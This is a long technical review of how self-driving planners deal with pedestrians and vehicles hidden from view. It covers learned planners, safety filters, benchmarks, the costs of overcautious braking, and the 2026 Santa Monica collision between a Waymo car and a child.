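A network trained on recorded driving might not need anyone to specify the probability that a child is behind a van. People slow down outside schools and beside stopped buses, so their recorded speeds already reflect how risky they judged each place to be. Engineers usually train an end-to-end system, a neural network that turns sensor data directly into a driving plan, to imitate recorded drives. They give it the camera images from a drive, compare its proposed path with the one the human drove, and adjust the network to reduce the difference. If drivers in the recordings slow beside a bus with open doors, the network learns to propose a lower speed near such a bus without representing a phantom pedestrian.

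### Why imitation may not teach caution

Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 passes of parked vans that look alike to the cameras. The driver held 11 m/s (25 mph) in 800 of them and slowed to 7 m/s in the other 200. A network trained to minimise the squared difference from these speeds will output the average, 10.2 m/s. One trained to minimise the absolute difference will output the median, 11 m/s, which is the same speed it would output if no driver had slowed.

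If those 200 drivers slowed because of a school sign, the network can learn to slow for the sign. If they slowed because they had seen a child run between the cars half a minute earlier, the images don't show the reason. The braking then looks random, and training either averages it away or links it to something unrelated in the picture.

Hidden road users also matter too rarely to have much effect on training. The nuScenes collection has 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, less than six hours of driving. In the test by Christianos and colleagues, knowing every hidden road user's path changed the plan in only 2% of the test's scenes, so a network that ignores them still matches the human driver in almost every scene. The recorded drivers also nearly always avoided collisions, so the recordings don't show what happens when a car fails to slow.

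Engineers can choose the training scenes to counter this. Chahe and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to describe hidden road users. Its average score on their questions was 0.54 when they picked training scenes in which the hidden road user would change the plan most, and 0.41 when they picked hidden road users at random. Ma and colleagues added demonstrations of safe responses in *OnCue* for the same purpose. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) describes "significant bottlenecks" in imitating human drivers when the view is blocked, and presents a network that produces a risk map instead.

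Simulators can generate as many rare scenes as engineers want, but the teacher is usually a program with access to the exact position of everyone in the scene. It brakes when a pedestrian is hidden behind a van and drives on when no one is there. The student has only cameras and other sensors, so the two scenes can look the same to it, and it cannot tell which action to copy.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, made the teacher ignore road users that were not visible to the student's cameras and drive more carefully where the student would be unsure, such as at night or when turning across oncoming traffic. They trained the same student network on the new demonstrations. Its driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for collisions and other infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones.

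Because they made both changes together, we can't tell how much removing the reactions to hidden road users affected the scores. The new teacher also does nothing about a hidden pedestrian until she comes into view, so a student can learn from it to brake promptly but is unlikely to learn to slow down before a blind spot.

### Remembering someone who disappeared

Training labels can teach a network that a hidden road user does not exist. Researchers using the nuScenes dataset usually drop the label of any road user who returned no lidar or radar points at that moment. A network that keeps predicting a pedestrian after she walks behind a truck is then penalized for a false detection. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *BeyondSight* that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes are fully hidden at any moment, many of them close to the car.

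They started from SparseDrive, an end-to-end network that represents each possible road user as a query, a list of numbers encoding its position and motion. SparseDrive refines its queries against the latest camera images. If nothing in the images supports a query, the query fades, and the planning part of the network stops allowing for that road user.

BeyondSight updates the queries in three steps:

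1. It moves the queries from the previous frame forward, using their past motion and no images.
2. It compares them with the new images and adds queries for road users who have just appeared. In training, only road users the sensors can detect count towards this step, so the network has no incentive to find hidden people in the images.
3. For each road user, it keeps whichever of the two versions has the higher confidence, refines it, and estimates whether the road user is currently observable.

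A pedestrian behind a truck does not appear in the images, but the network's representation of her from the first step can persist. The rest of the network then predicts her path and plans around her as it would for anyone else.

Training a system to detect hidden road users requires labels for them, which Papais and colleagues had to construct. They interpolated across each gap in a recorded track, or extended the track a short way if the road user never reappeared. This raised the number of labels from 932,000 to 1.33 million. With the original labels, BeyondSight's design still scored zero at detecting hidden road users. With the new labels, plain SparseDrive scored 0.021 and the full BeyondSight 0.249, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

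The table compares BeyondSight with SparseDrive trained on the original labels. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human drove over the next three seconds. The last two rows cover 600 validation samples in which a hidden moving road user comes within 12 m of the planned path in the next four seconds.

| Measure | SparseDrive | BeyondSight |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hidden road users (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.249 |
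| Detecting observable road users (0 to 1) | 0.415 | 0.421 |
| Path error, all samples | 0.61 m | 0.54 m |
| Planned collisions, all samples | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Path error, 600 samples | 0.64 m | 0.56 m |
| Planned collisions, 600 samples | 0.163% | 0.08% |

BeyondSight halved the planned collisions in the 600 samples, but 0.163% of 600 is about one sample, so the difference may be only one or two plans. Path error, which is steadier evidence, fell by 8 cm in these samples and 7 cm overall, so most of the gain may come from a better picture of traffic in general rather than of hidden road users in particular.

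In one scene illustrated by Papais and colleagues, another vehicle completely hides a road user. SparseDrive stops tracking the hidden road user and plans a path across its future track, while BeyondSight leaves more room. However, the car never drove these plans. The test compares them with a recording, in which the other road users move as they did when it was made.

If a cyclist stops behind a bus, a set-based planner still accounts for her because it tracks the places where a hidden road user could be. BeyondSight instead carries forward a learned estimate of her position, which can become inaccurate if she does something unusual. Papais and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can become outdated during a long occlusion, and that their labels leave out sudden stops and turns made out of view. The test therefore over-represents road users who carry on as before.

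The method covers only road users the car has already detected, so it has no earlier query to carry forward for a child who was behind the van all along.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains driving software in a simulator, without relying on recordings of drivers. The software gains points for progress, loses them for collisions, and gradually settles on the behaviour that earns the most. Every run can include a hidden pedestrian, and the software can hit her thousands of times without hurting anyone. Wang and colleagues cite attempts from 2018 and 2020 to train cars this way for occluded junctions.

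Two more recent projects instead use a crossing in the CARLA simulator where a parked van hides the pedestrian. Either the car detects her briefly before the van hides her, or she stays hidden until she steps out. In *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), the software has only a dashboard camera and controls only the car's speed. In some runs, a smaller vehicle partly hides her. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) trains the software on recorded drives, with rewards designed to match human judgement.

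In the busiest version of both tests, 40% of the 50 pedestrians run, but at only 6 km/h (1.7 m/s). Koschi and Althoff assume that even walkers may move at 2 m/s. By the earlier formula, a car passing 1 m from a hidden pedestrian can drive at up to 8 mph and still avoid her if she moves at 1.7 m/s, but at only 1 mph if she is a child running at 3 m/s. Software that avoids every pedestrian in these tests could still drive far too fast to avoid a real runner.

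A person also crosses in both versions of the scene. Software trained only on such runs can learn that a van at a crossing always hides a person, and it would then slow for every van. Software can also learn to slow too little, like the fast but collision-prone planner trained by reinforcement learning in Chen and colleagues' test. Which way the software errs depends on how often the simulator produces a person and how many points the software loses for a collision, so engineers still have to choose much the same numbers as for a planner that weighs expected costs.

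### Putting the hazard into words

A vision-language model might supply the missing reason for caution, because it has learned from text and images about much more than driving that children run out from behind buses. Vision-language-action models write a short explanation and then produce a path.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, collected 523 driving scenes in which a visible clue, such as a leading car's brake lights, comes before a hazard that is still out of view. The clue appears a median of 1.63 s before the hazard. They trained models on some of the scenes to describe the situation, name the clue, infer the hazard and recommend an action. A separate language model then scored their answers on the test scenes against what experts had written.

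After training, the largest Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, raised its score for recommended actions from 0.60 to 0.81. Its score for inferring the right hazard rose only from 0.36 to 0.39, well within the margin of error for a test set of about 78 scenes. The model therefore became much better at recommending a sensible response, such as slowing down and staying in lane, but not clearly better at working out what was hidden. The researchers found that about four in five of its weak answers linked a road user to the wrong place or movement.

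Speed is also a problem. This model took 2.35 s to give its full answer on a data-centre graphics card, so in more than half of the scenes the hazard would be in view before the answer was ready. A smaller model took 1.49 s. The models that Chahe and colleagues trained took only 0.05 to 0.32 s, but the best of them averaged just 0.59 on the questions, and many of the road users counted as hidden were up to 40% visible.

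Liu and colleagues also tested the effect on planning, using ordinary recorded traffic. They fed the model's internal numbers, rather than its sentences, into a small planning network. The planning score stayed at 67.1 out of 100 when they asked the untrained model to reason about clues, but rose to 71.1 when they trained it on the hidden-hazard scenes. They left driving a car on the resulting plans for later work.

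### Whether the words steer the car

*More Than Meets the Eye?*, a 2025 study, trained driving models with and without written reasoning. Removing the reasoning had little effect on planning scores, but removing data on the car's own motion and navigation lowered them sharply. The study concluded that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not cause the plan.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested finished models more directly. They changed the explanation a model had written, then had the model produce its path from the changed text and the same images. The four models included Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper (2025) reports that reinforcement learning improved consistency between that model's reasoning and actions by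 37%.

The first two columns give the average shift in the path beyond what a harmless rewording caused. For comparison, the third gives the shift when the researchers blanked out the cameras. The last column shows how often a model that wrote "left" or "right" ended up on that side.

| Model | Explanation deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
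| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | None | 2.41 m | Too few cases |

Changing Alpamayo-1.5's written decision moved its path a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, the largest such effect for any model. Both Alpamayo models went in the direction they had stated only about half the time, as expected by chance. This may be partly because a bend in the road can easily outweigh a small nudge to one side. AutoVLA nearly always did what it had written, but removing the text altogether affected it more than changing the decision did. Its text and path probably agree because both come from the same images.

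Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model had named in its explanation, then ran the model again. The new explanation never mentioned the missing object, but the new path did not always match that explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify which things in a scene affect the car's behaviour. Some questions concerned road users who don't matter yet but could within half a second, such as a pedestrian at the kerb. Planning for hidden road users needs the same kind of judgement. The models answered 48.5% of these questions correctly on average, while guessing would score about 46% on the whole test. Scores on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned path (−0.1), though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate link.

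All of these experiments on words and paths involve road users or objects that are at least partly in view. No one has yet shown that a written warning such as "a child may be behind the van" makes one of these models slow down, and the weak effect of the words in ordinary scenes is a reason to doubt that it would.

### What robotaxi companies have published

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part combines camera, lidar and radar data over time to identify objects and provide other information for quick reactions. The slow part, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the slow part can prompt the car to turn round or take another route even if the lanes are clear.

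Both parts feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. Waymo's large versions of these models are too big to run in a car, so it trains smaller ones to copy them. The company once relied heavily on data from human drivers, but it now has far more from driverless cars. Other software flags poor driving in the driverless data, and the company generates better alternatives to train on. The system also learns by reinforcement in simulation, so it no longer simply imitates people.

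Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer, a "hard backstop", that checks every path the model generates against physical limits and traffic law. It adds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, gives a related reason, that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios says Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems, and notes that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo.

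Waymo doesn't mention hidden road users in either post. It doesn't disclose whether the system places phantoms behind parked vans, what top speed it assumes for a child, or whether the slow part affects the car's speed near a school. It also doesn't disclose whether the checking layer treats unseen space as possibly occupied, or how often it rejects a path. Waymo researchers have published a model of how careful drivers slow for a stopped bus, but that doesn't show that the cars use it.

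### Pairing a learned planner with a safety filter

Tian and Swaminathan (2025), in *Robust MPC-based Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving under Occlusion*, argue that end-to-end planners may be able to allow for hidden road users but are too hard to inspect for anyone to rely on that. They propose a module that estimates the risk from occlusions. The car follows its normal plan unless the risk is high, in which case the module replans using the reachable sets of hidden pedestrians and vehicles. In simulation, the module cut the collision rate from over 10% to zero compared with a conventional planner, but the paper's comparison doesn't show how much it would add to a learned one.

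The case for pairing a learned planner with a filter is strongest at junctions. The filter's check does not depend on how the planner arrived at its path, so it works equally well on a network trained without examples of hidden cars. It also does not depend on training data, which is the weakest point of learned planners. But the filter only helps with hidden road users if it tests paths against phantoms as well as detected objects.

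The filter can do less beside parked vans. Suppose a learned planner proposes passing a van at 25 mph with a gap of 1.5 m. A filter that assumes pedestrians walk at 1.5 m/s would cut the speed to 19 mph. One that assumes they run at 3 m/s would cut it to 5 mph, which is too slow for a whole street. An engineer who chooses the first filter relies on the learned planner to slow down for runners. If the network has learned from human drivers to go 12 mph outside a school, the filter never intervenes there, and the safety of a child who runs out depends on what the network learned.

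The planner and the filter can also fail together. If the filter takes its list of objects and its map of clear space from the same network as the planner, one missed detection affects both. A separate, simpler calculation of the field of view from raw lidar would make that less likely.

A filter can also improve the planner, because each override marks a blind spot that the network approached too fast. Training the network on these cases would teach it to slow earlier and more gently, whereas the filter alone braked hard at the last moment at the hill crest. However, the overrides reflect the filter's assumptions, so a network trained with a very cautious filter would also learn to crawl.

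## What does too much caution cost, and how is the trade-off measured?

A car that passes a 30 m blind stretch at 5 m/s (11 mph) instead of 10 m/s (22 mph) takes 6 s instead of 3 s, so it loses 3 s. It loses more time braking beforehand and speeding up afterwards. At a gentle 2 m/s², each change of speed takes 2.5 s and covers 18.75 m, which the car would otherwise drive in 1.9 s. In all, the car loses about 4.25 s.

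On a 1 km street with ten such stretches, the trip takes about 142 s instead of 100 s. With twenty, the stretches are only 20 m apart, so the car reaches only 8 m/s before braking again, and the trip takes 181 s. Driving the whole street at a steady 5 m/s would take 200 s but spare the passengers twenty rounds of braking and accelerating. Cars stuck behind also lose time. If four follow it down the street with ten stretches, the five vehicles together lose about three and a half minutes.

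Hesitant driving can also put people off riding. Bindley (2025) interviewed a San Francisco passenger for *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. The passenger had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo's cars but until recently avoided them for trips downtown. One had kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

### Braking that surprises the driver behind

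Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 10 m/s and another car is following too closely, 10 m behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and can then brake at 6 m/s². If the self-driving car brakes to a stop at 6 m/s², the other car hits it at about 17 mph. If it brakes at 2 m/s² instead, the gap never shrinks below about 6.6 m.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated hard braking by the robotaxis of Cruise, a General Motors company. It analysed 7,632 reports of hard braking and concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, according to ABC News' *US closes one of 2 probes into behavior of GM Cruise*. Four of these crashes injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. That is about one crash for every 760 hard stops. But NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate,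 so some of the stops may have prevented a collision.

Cruise's recall notice gave several causes for the unexpected braking. The software could mispredict the path of a vehicle close behind, the car's sensors were less precise at short range, and the software could react wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Only the last of these resembles over-caution about a hidden road user, and the notice doesn't give the number of crashes, out of 10, that each cause led to.

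NHTSA found that hard braking by cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. In its recall filing, Zoox acknowledged that the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), this could happen when the light had just turned green for the Zoox car and a cyclist was in or near the adjacent crosswalk. The software could also brake hard when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind. NHTSA's recall notice (2025) covers 258 vehicles. Needless caution has therefore contributed to injuries, although the software was reacting to road users it had detected, not to phantoms.

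### What rear-end crash studies can separate

Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, examined crash reports from companies testing automated cars in California between 2014 and 2020. Other drivers rear-ended these cars 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars in a large American study that recorded everyday driving. City traffic explains part of the gap, since the human rate rose to 7.6 in business and industrial areas.

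Other drivers hit the automated cars more often when the cars were stopped than when they were moving. Goodall therefore thought that where and when the cars stopped at junctions was a more plausible factor in these crashes than unexpectedly hard braking. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes eight similar crashes. In six, the Waymo car had stopped for a traffic signal or sign, and in the other two it was slowing gradually.

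*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found that, in autonomous mode, the odds that a crash was a rear-end crash were 49% higher if the car was decelerating. This suggests that braking may be a factor, but it does not show over-caution, because a car that slows for a red light is also decelerating.

More recent figures look better for automated cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Other drivers ran into the back of these cars 0.26 times per million miles, versus 0.43 for human-driven cars in the same areas. The Waymo figure is based on 13 crashes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% below the human rate to 3% above it. Goodall counted even the slightest contact,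 so the two studies' rates can't be compared directly.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares how often cars are the striking or the struck vehicle, which requires no mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle struck them, while the ratio for human-driven cars is one to one. The method assumes that a car is struck in proportion to how much it drives. If automated cars provoke rear-end crashes by braking abruptly, the ratio makes them look better at avoiding collisions than they are.

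Jang found no sign that automated cars were hit unusually often while stopped. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated vehicles were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. This is weak evidence about abrupt braking, however, because a car that has just braked hard may still be rolling when the driver behind hits it.

None of these studies records whether a car had slowed for a blind spot, or whether anyone was there. Teoh and colleagues count a car that braked for a pedestrian and was then hit from behind as an ordinary rear-end crash. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means their totals don't show why the car braked. To identify over-caution, researchers would need the companies' logs of what the software was reacting to, and would have to check whether the danger was real.

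### Blocked lanes and drivers who squeeze past

NHTSA also looked at Cruise cars that stopped in traffic and stayed there, and found no crashes or injuries from these stops. GM Authority notes that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and how easily others could detect it. The evidence therefore suggests that the main harm was lost time.

Drivers behind a slow car can be tempted to overtake when it is risky. Suppose a driver at 10 m/s overtakes a self-driving car that is passing parked vans at 5 m/s. To get from 10 m behind it to 10 m in front, the driver has to gain about 30 m, counting both cars' lengths, which takes 6 s and 60 m of road. An oncoming car at 10 m/s covers another 60 m in that time, so the driver needs 120 m of clear road. The self-driving car also blocks the driver's view of the vans, so the driver may see a child who steps out in front of it very late.

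There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. In Jang's data on sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. That fits drivers squeezing past stopped robotaxis, but some of the robotaxis may have been stopped at a red light or to pick up a passenger.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

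In December 2025, Bindley reported in the Wall Street Journal that Waymo had been making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. He gave the example of a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck. Drivers may not cross a double yellow line, but they also may not obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round the truck, as a human driver would.

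Reactions to Waymo's more assertive driving were mixed. One passenger who used to avoid Waymo downtown now rides there and thinks the cars handle as well as an Uber driver, though she finds they sometimes pass other cars more closely than a person would. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no way to ticket a car without a driver. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, called the change "bizarre" and argued that it undermines the company's reputation for safety. Insurers will find it difficult to tell an acceptable assertive manoeuvre from a breach of the duty of care, according to Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans*.

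Most of these examples concern road users the car can detect, and Ludwick didn't mention blind spots, but the changes still affect how the car must handle them. A car that drives closer to parked vans has less time to react if someone steps out, so it has to slow down more to be equally safe.

The crash data can't yet show whether the change made the cars more or less safe. The comparisons by Teoh and colleagues and by Jang both end in 2024, before the behaviour Bindley describes.

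### Measures and how they mislead

Researchers use several measures to weigh caution against safety:

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of runs that end in contact | A touch at walking pace counts as much as a hit at 25 mph |
| Impact speed | Speed at the moment of contact | The average can rise because a planner has avoided the mildest collisions |
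| Passing time or progress | Seconds needed, or metres covered in a fixed time | Runs that end in a collision may drop out of the average |
| Hard-braking count | Stops harsher than a chosen limit | Necessary and needless braking count alike |
| Interventions | Takeovers by a safety driver, or overrides by a safety filter | The number depends on how cautious the driver or filter is |

A low collision rate can also come from timing. Ma and colleagues tested LatentDriver, a learned planner, on the same conflicts with cyclists while varying how long the cyclist was in view beforehand. In 29 situations, the car avoided a cyclist who appeared 1 s before the conflict but hit one who appeared 3 s before it. The car was usually about a second ahead of the schedule the test assumed, so it had probably passed before the late-appearing cyclist arrived. When the cyclist appeared early, the car typically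 didn't brake at all.

A slow car can also avoid a collision by arriving after the hidden person has crossed. Ma and colleagues therefore also count successes, which exclude runs where the car drove so slowly that the encounter never began, or where it was more than 0.2 s behind schedule when a moving road user appeared. In the hardest pedestrian tests, a simple planner set to drive slowly avoided a collision in 88% of runs, but only 6% counted as successes.

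Runs without a collision can also differ widely in caution. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades them from ultra-conservative to aggressive. One grade uses post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving the point of conflict and the other reaching it. Of 210 collision-free runs, 108 were ultra-conservative, with a gap of 5 to 9 s, and 58 were aggressive, with a gap of less than 1 s. Only three were normal. Averaging these runs could suggest moderate driving, even though the car was almost always too cautious or too bold.

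### Comparing planners along a curve

Most planners have a setting that trades time for safety, such as the assumed top speed of a phantom or the starting belief that someone is there. In the test by Chen and colleagues, a higher starting belief meant fewer collisions but longer runs. Each value of the setting gives a collision rate and a travel time, and these pairs form a curve.

Comparing two planners fairly requires running each at many levels of caution and comparing their collision rates at the same travel time. Suppose planner A collides in 4% of runs and takes 20 s, while planner B collides in 2% and takes 25 s. B isn't necessarily better, because a more cautious setting of A might also take 25 s and collide in only 1% of runs. If A has fewer collisions at some travel times and B has fewer at others, the better planner depends on how much delay people will accept.

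Ma and colleagues' results show why single points are hard to interpret. The table covers encounters where their search found a safe manoeuvre only if the car began it before the road user came into view. Distance is the median the car covered in 4 s with the hidden road user removed.

| Planner | Pedestrians: collisions, distance | Cyclists: collisions, distance | Vehicles: collisions, distance |
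|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to visible traffic | 100%, 40.9 m | 100%, 42.8 m | 100%, 62.7 m |
| Same planner, set to drive slower | 11.6%, 23.9 m | 21.2%, 24.1 m | 11.1%, 36.7 m |
| Same planner, with phantoms | 23.7%, 17.1 m | 32.6%, 20.8 m | 16.0%, 49.3 m |
| PDM-Closed | 83.8%, 41.1 m | 87.9%, 42.6 m | 69.4%, 60.8 m |
| LatentDriver | 73.9%, 45.6 m | 79.2%, 45.6 m | 90.3%, 63.7 m |

With pedestrians and cyclists, driving slower beat adding phantoms on both distance covered and collisions. With vehicles, the planner with phantoms covered a third more distance but collided more often, so the table doesn't show which is better. It includes only one setting for each planner, and different assumptions about the phantoms might reverse the result for pedestrians.

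Ma and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison with LatentDriver, the planner they retrained on safe responses. Retraining also made it drive more slowly, so they picked out the tests in which it travelled at least as far as a version trained only on ordinary recordings. In these tests, its rate of collisions with the hidden road user was still 35 percentage points lower, compared with 55 points lower across all tests, so slower driving does not explain all of the gain. However, contact with other road users, which this rate leaves out, rose from 0.4% to 4.6% of all tests.

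### How often someone is there

Whether a test favours a cautious planner also depends on how often the simulator puts a person in the blind spot. In an invented example, a fast planner collides in 20% of passes when someone steps out, and a cautious one collides in 2%. The cautious planner takes 3 s longer on every pass, even when nobody is there.

| How often someone steps out | Collisions avoided per 100,000 passes | Delay per collision avoided |
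|---|---|---|
| Every pass | 18,000 | 17 s |
| 1 in 10 | 1,800 | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18 | 4.6 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18 | 19 days |

The planners behave identically in every row, but the total delay from caution looks negligible in the top row and large in the bottom one. The 19 days in the bottom row are the sum of 3 s delays over more than half a million passes. Many people would accept that total delay to save a child's life, but fewer would accept it to prevent a bruise.

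Most published tests place someone in the blind spot. Ma and colleagues insert a hidden road user in every encounter, and everyone in the test by Chen and colleagues enters the road. Such tests can rank planners by how well they avoid people, but they favour planners that slow down everywhere. Reporting results separately for occupied and empty blind spots corrects this, and Ma and colleagues do so by also measuring distance with the road user removed. Readers can then weight the two results by the probability that someone is hidden on a particular street.

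### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

Instead of placing hidden road users by hand or at random, Tan and colleagues search for the one that would cause the most trouble. Their method, published in September 2026, starts with the possible hidden states that are consistent with the last few frames of a recording. It then runs in rounds:

1. From these states, the software generates hidden vehicles' paths that obey physics, the map and traffic rules, and looks for ones that would hit the self-driving car on its current plan.
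2. For each such path, it searches for the car's best response. A response that avoids contact earns a score of up to 100 for reaching the destination smoothly and keeping its distance.
3. It picks the hidden path that leaves the car with the lowest best score, and the car adopts its response to that path as its new plan.

The rounds stop when the score no longer falls, when the software finds no path that would hit the car, or when no response avoids a collision.

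The researchers ran the search on eight scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic. In six, it found a vehicle that would have hit the car on its original plan, and in the other two it found none. The car could avoid all six collisions by changing its plan, and its scores in those scenes ranged from 84.7 to 96.3 and averaged 91.2. The collisions with the original plan therefore overstated the danger, since the car could prevent them with a modest loss of progress or comfort.

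"Avoidable" is defined generously here, because the software already knows the hidden vehicle's path when it chooses the car's response. A real car can respond to a particular vehicle only after detecting it or inferring that it is there. The test by Ma and colleagues makes this distinction.

The search also doesn't measure how often such vehicles occur. It looks for the most troublesome legal path, and a path that a driver takes once in ten million trips counts as much as an everyday one. The rate of six scenes in eight doesn't apply to streets in general, because the researchers sampled only from scenes with a relevant blind area. An empty result doesn't prove that a scene is safe, because the search tries a limited number of paths.

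When Ma and colleagues replayed the road users recorded in 33,648 Waymo logs, only three vehicle conflicts met their criteria, while their generator produced 13,572. The comparison is rough, and the three conflicts don't give a rate for real streets, because a simulated reference car replaced the recorded one. The results do show why researchers have to construct these encounters, and why the number they construct can't be used to estimate how often such encounters happen.

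### Tests that researchers could share

Researchers have no widely used standard test for occlusion. Nyberg and colleagues test their planner on their own hill-crest scenario, and other groups use their own junctions, parked trucks or crossings. A planner that does well in one study may never have been tested on the situation in another.

Some recent collections could become common tests, but they have gaps. The 600 samples that Papais and colleagues selected don't let the car carry out its own plans, and the scenes that Chahe and colleagues collected include no empty blind spots.

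The test by Ma and colleagues comes closest to a shared benchmark. Its code is public, it covers pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and the planner under test drives the car through 644 encounters. It also separates collisions the car could not have avoided from those caused by slow reactions. An earlier approach attributes a collision to occlusion if it disappears when the obstruction is made transparent. When Ma and colleagues applied that rule to PDM-Closed, it selected 56 collisions, but in 35 of them the car could still have avoided the road user after they appeared.

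When the test assumed the car drove 20% slower, about half of the pedestrian and cyclist encounters that had required early action could be avoided by reacting after the person appeared. This is evidence for slowing down, but it also means that a benchmark's share of "unavoidable" cases depends on the speed its designers chose.

A larger gap is that the other traffic replays its recorded movements whatever the self-driving car does. In 124 of the 644 tests, the inserted road user overlapped with a recorded one because the recorded one couldn't give way. A recorded driver behind the self-driving car can't brake either, so the test can't show whether a real driver would have stopped in time. The success measure counts contact with other traffic only when the self-driving car is at fault. A planner that brakes hard for an empty blind spot would therefore probably lose progress but not be penalised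 if a driver hit it from behind.

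## How have robotaxis handled hidden road users, compared with careful human drivers?

Researchers decide where the hidden people are in a simulator, but on real streets they have to learn from crashes. The best-documented crash happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school.

### The collision in Santa Monica

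According to the NTSB, the car had just let a passenger out at the stop sign in front of the school. At about 8:30 a.m., in clear weather, it turned left and drove north along 24th Street with nobody on board. On the other side of the street, five southbound vehicles were queuing for the junction. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, moved towards its front and quickly crossed the street through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, which stood between her and the approaching car.

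The car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A Waymo employee who assists the cars remotely from Michigan called 911.

The street has a 25 mph school-zone limit at that point. An adjacent 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, a distance the car covers in 1.6 s at 17 mph. If the car obeyed the 15 mph limit, it was speeding up as it approached the gap. The safety board has not said how fast the car was going in the 15 mph zone, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether it was holding 17 mph as a precaution or still accelerating after the turn.

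The girl came from the car's left and the contact was near its right headlight, so she had crossed almost the car's full width. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but the safety board, which had video from the school and the car, says the SUV was in the queue. For a planner, a queue outside a school at drop-off is a stronger warning than a double-parked SUV, because children may be about to get out of any vehicle in it. Santa Monica police said the girl entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

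Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026. In its preliminary report, released in March, the safety board gave no probable cause and said it intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes.

### Would an attentive driver have done worse?

Five days after the crash, Waymo defended its car in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It says a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

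The 14 mph figure comes from what the post calls Waymo's "peer-reviewed model". TechCrunch's *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that Waymo used this model before its current one, so it is almost certainly NIEON, short for "non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict".

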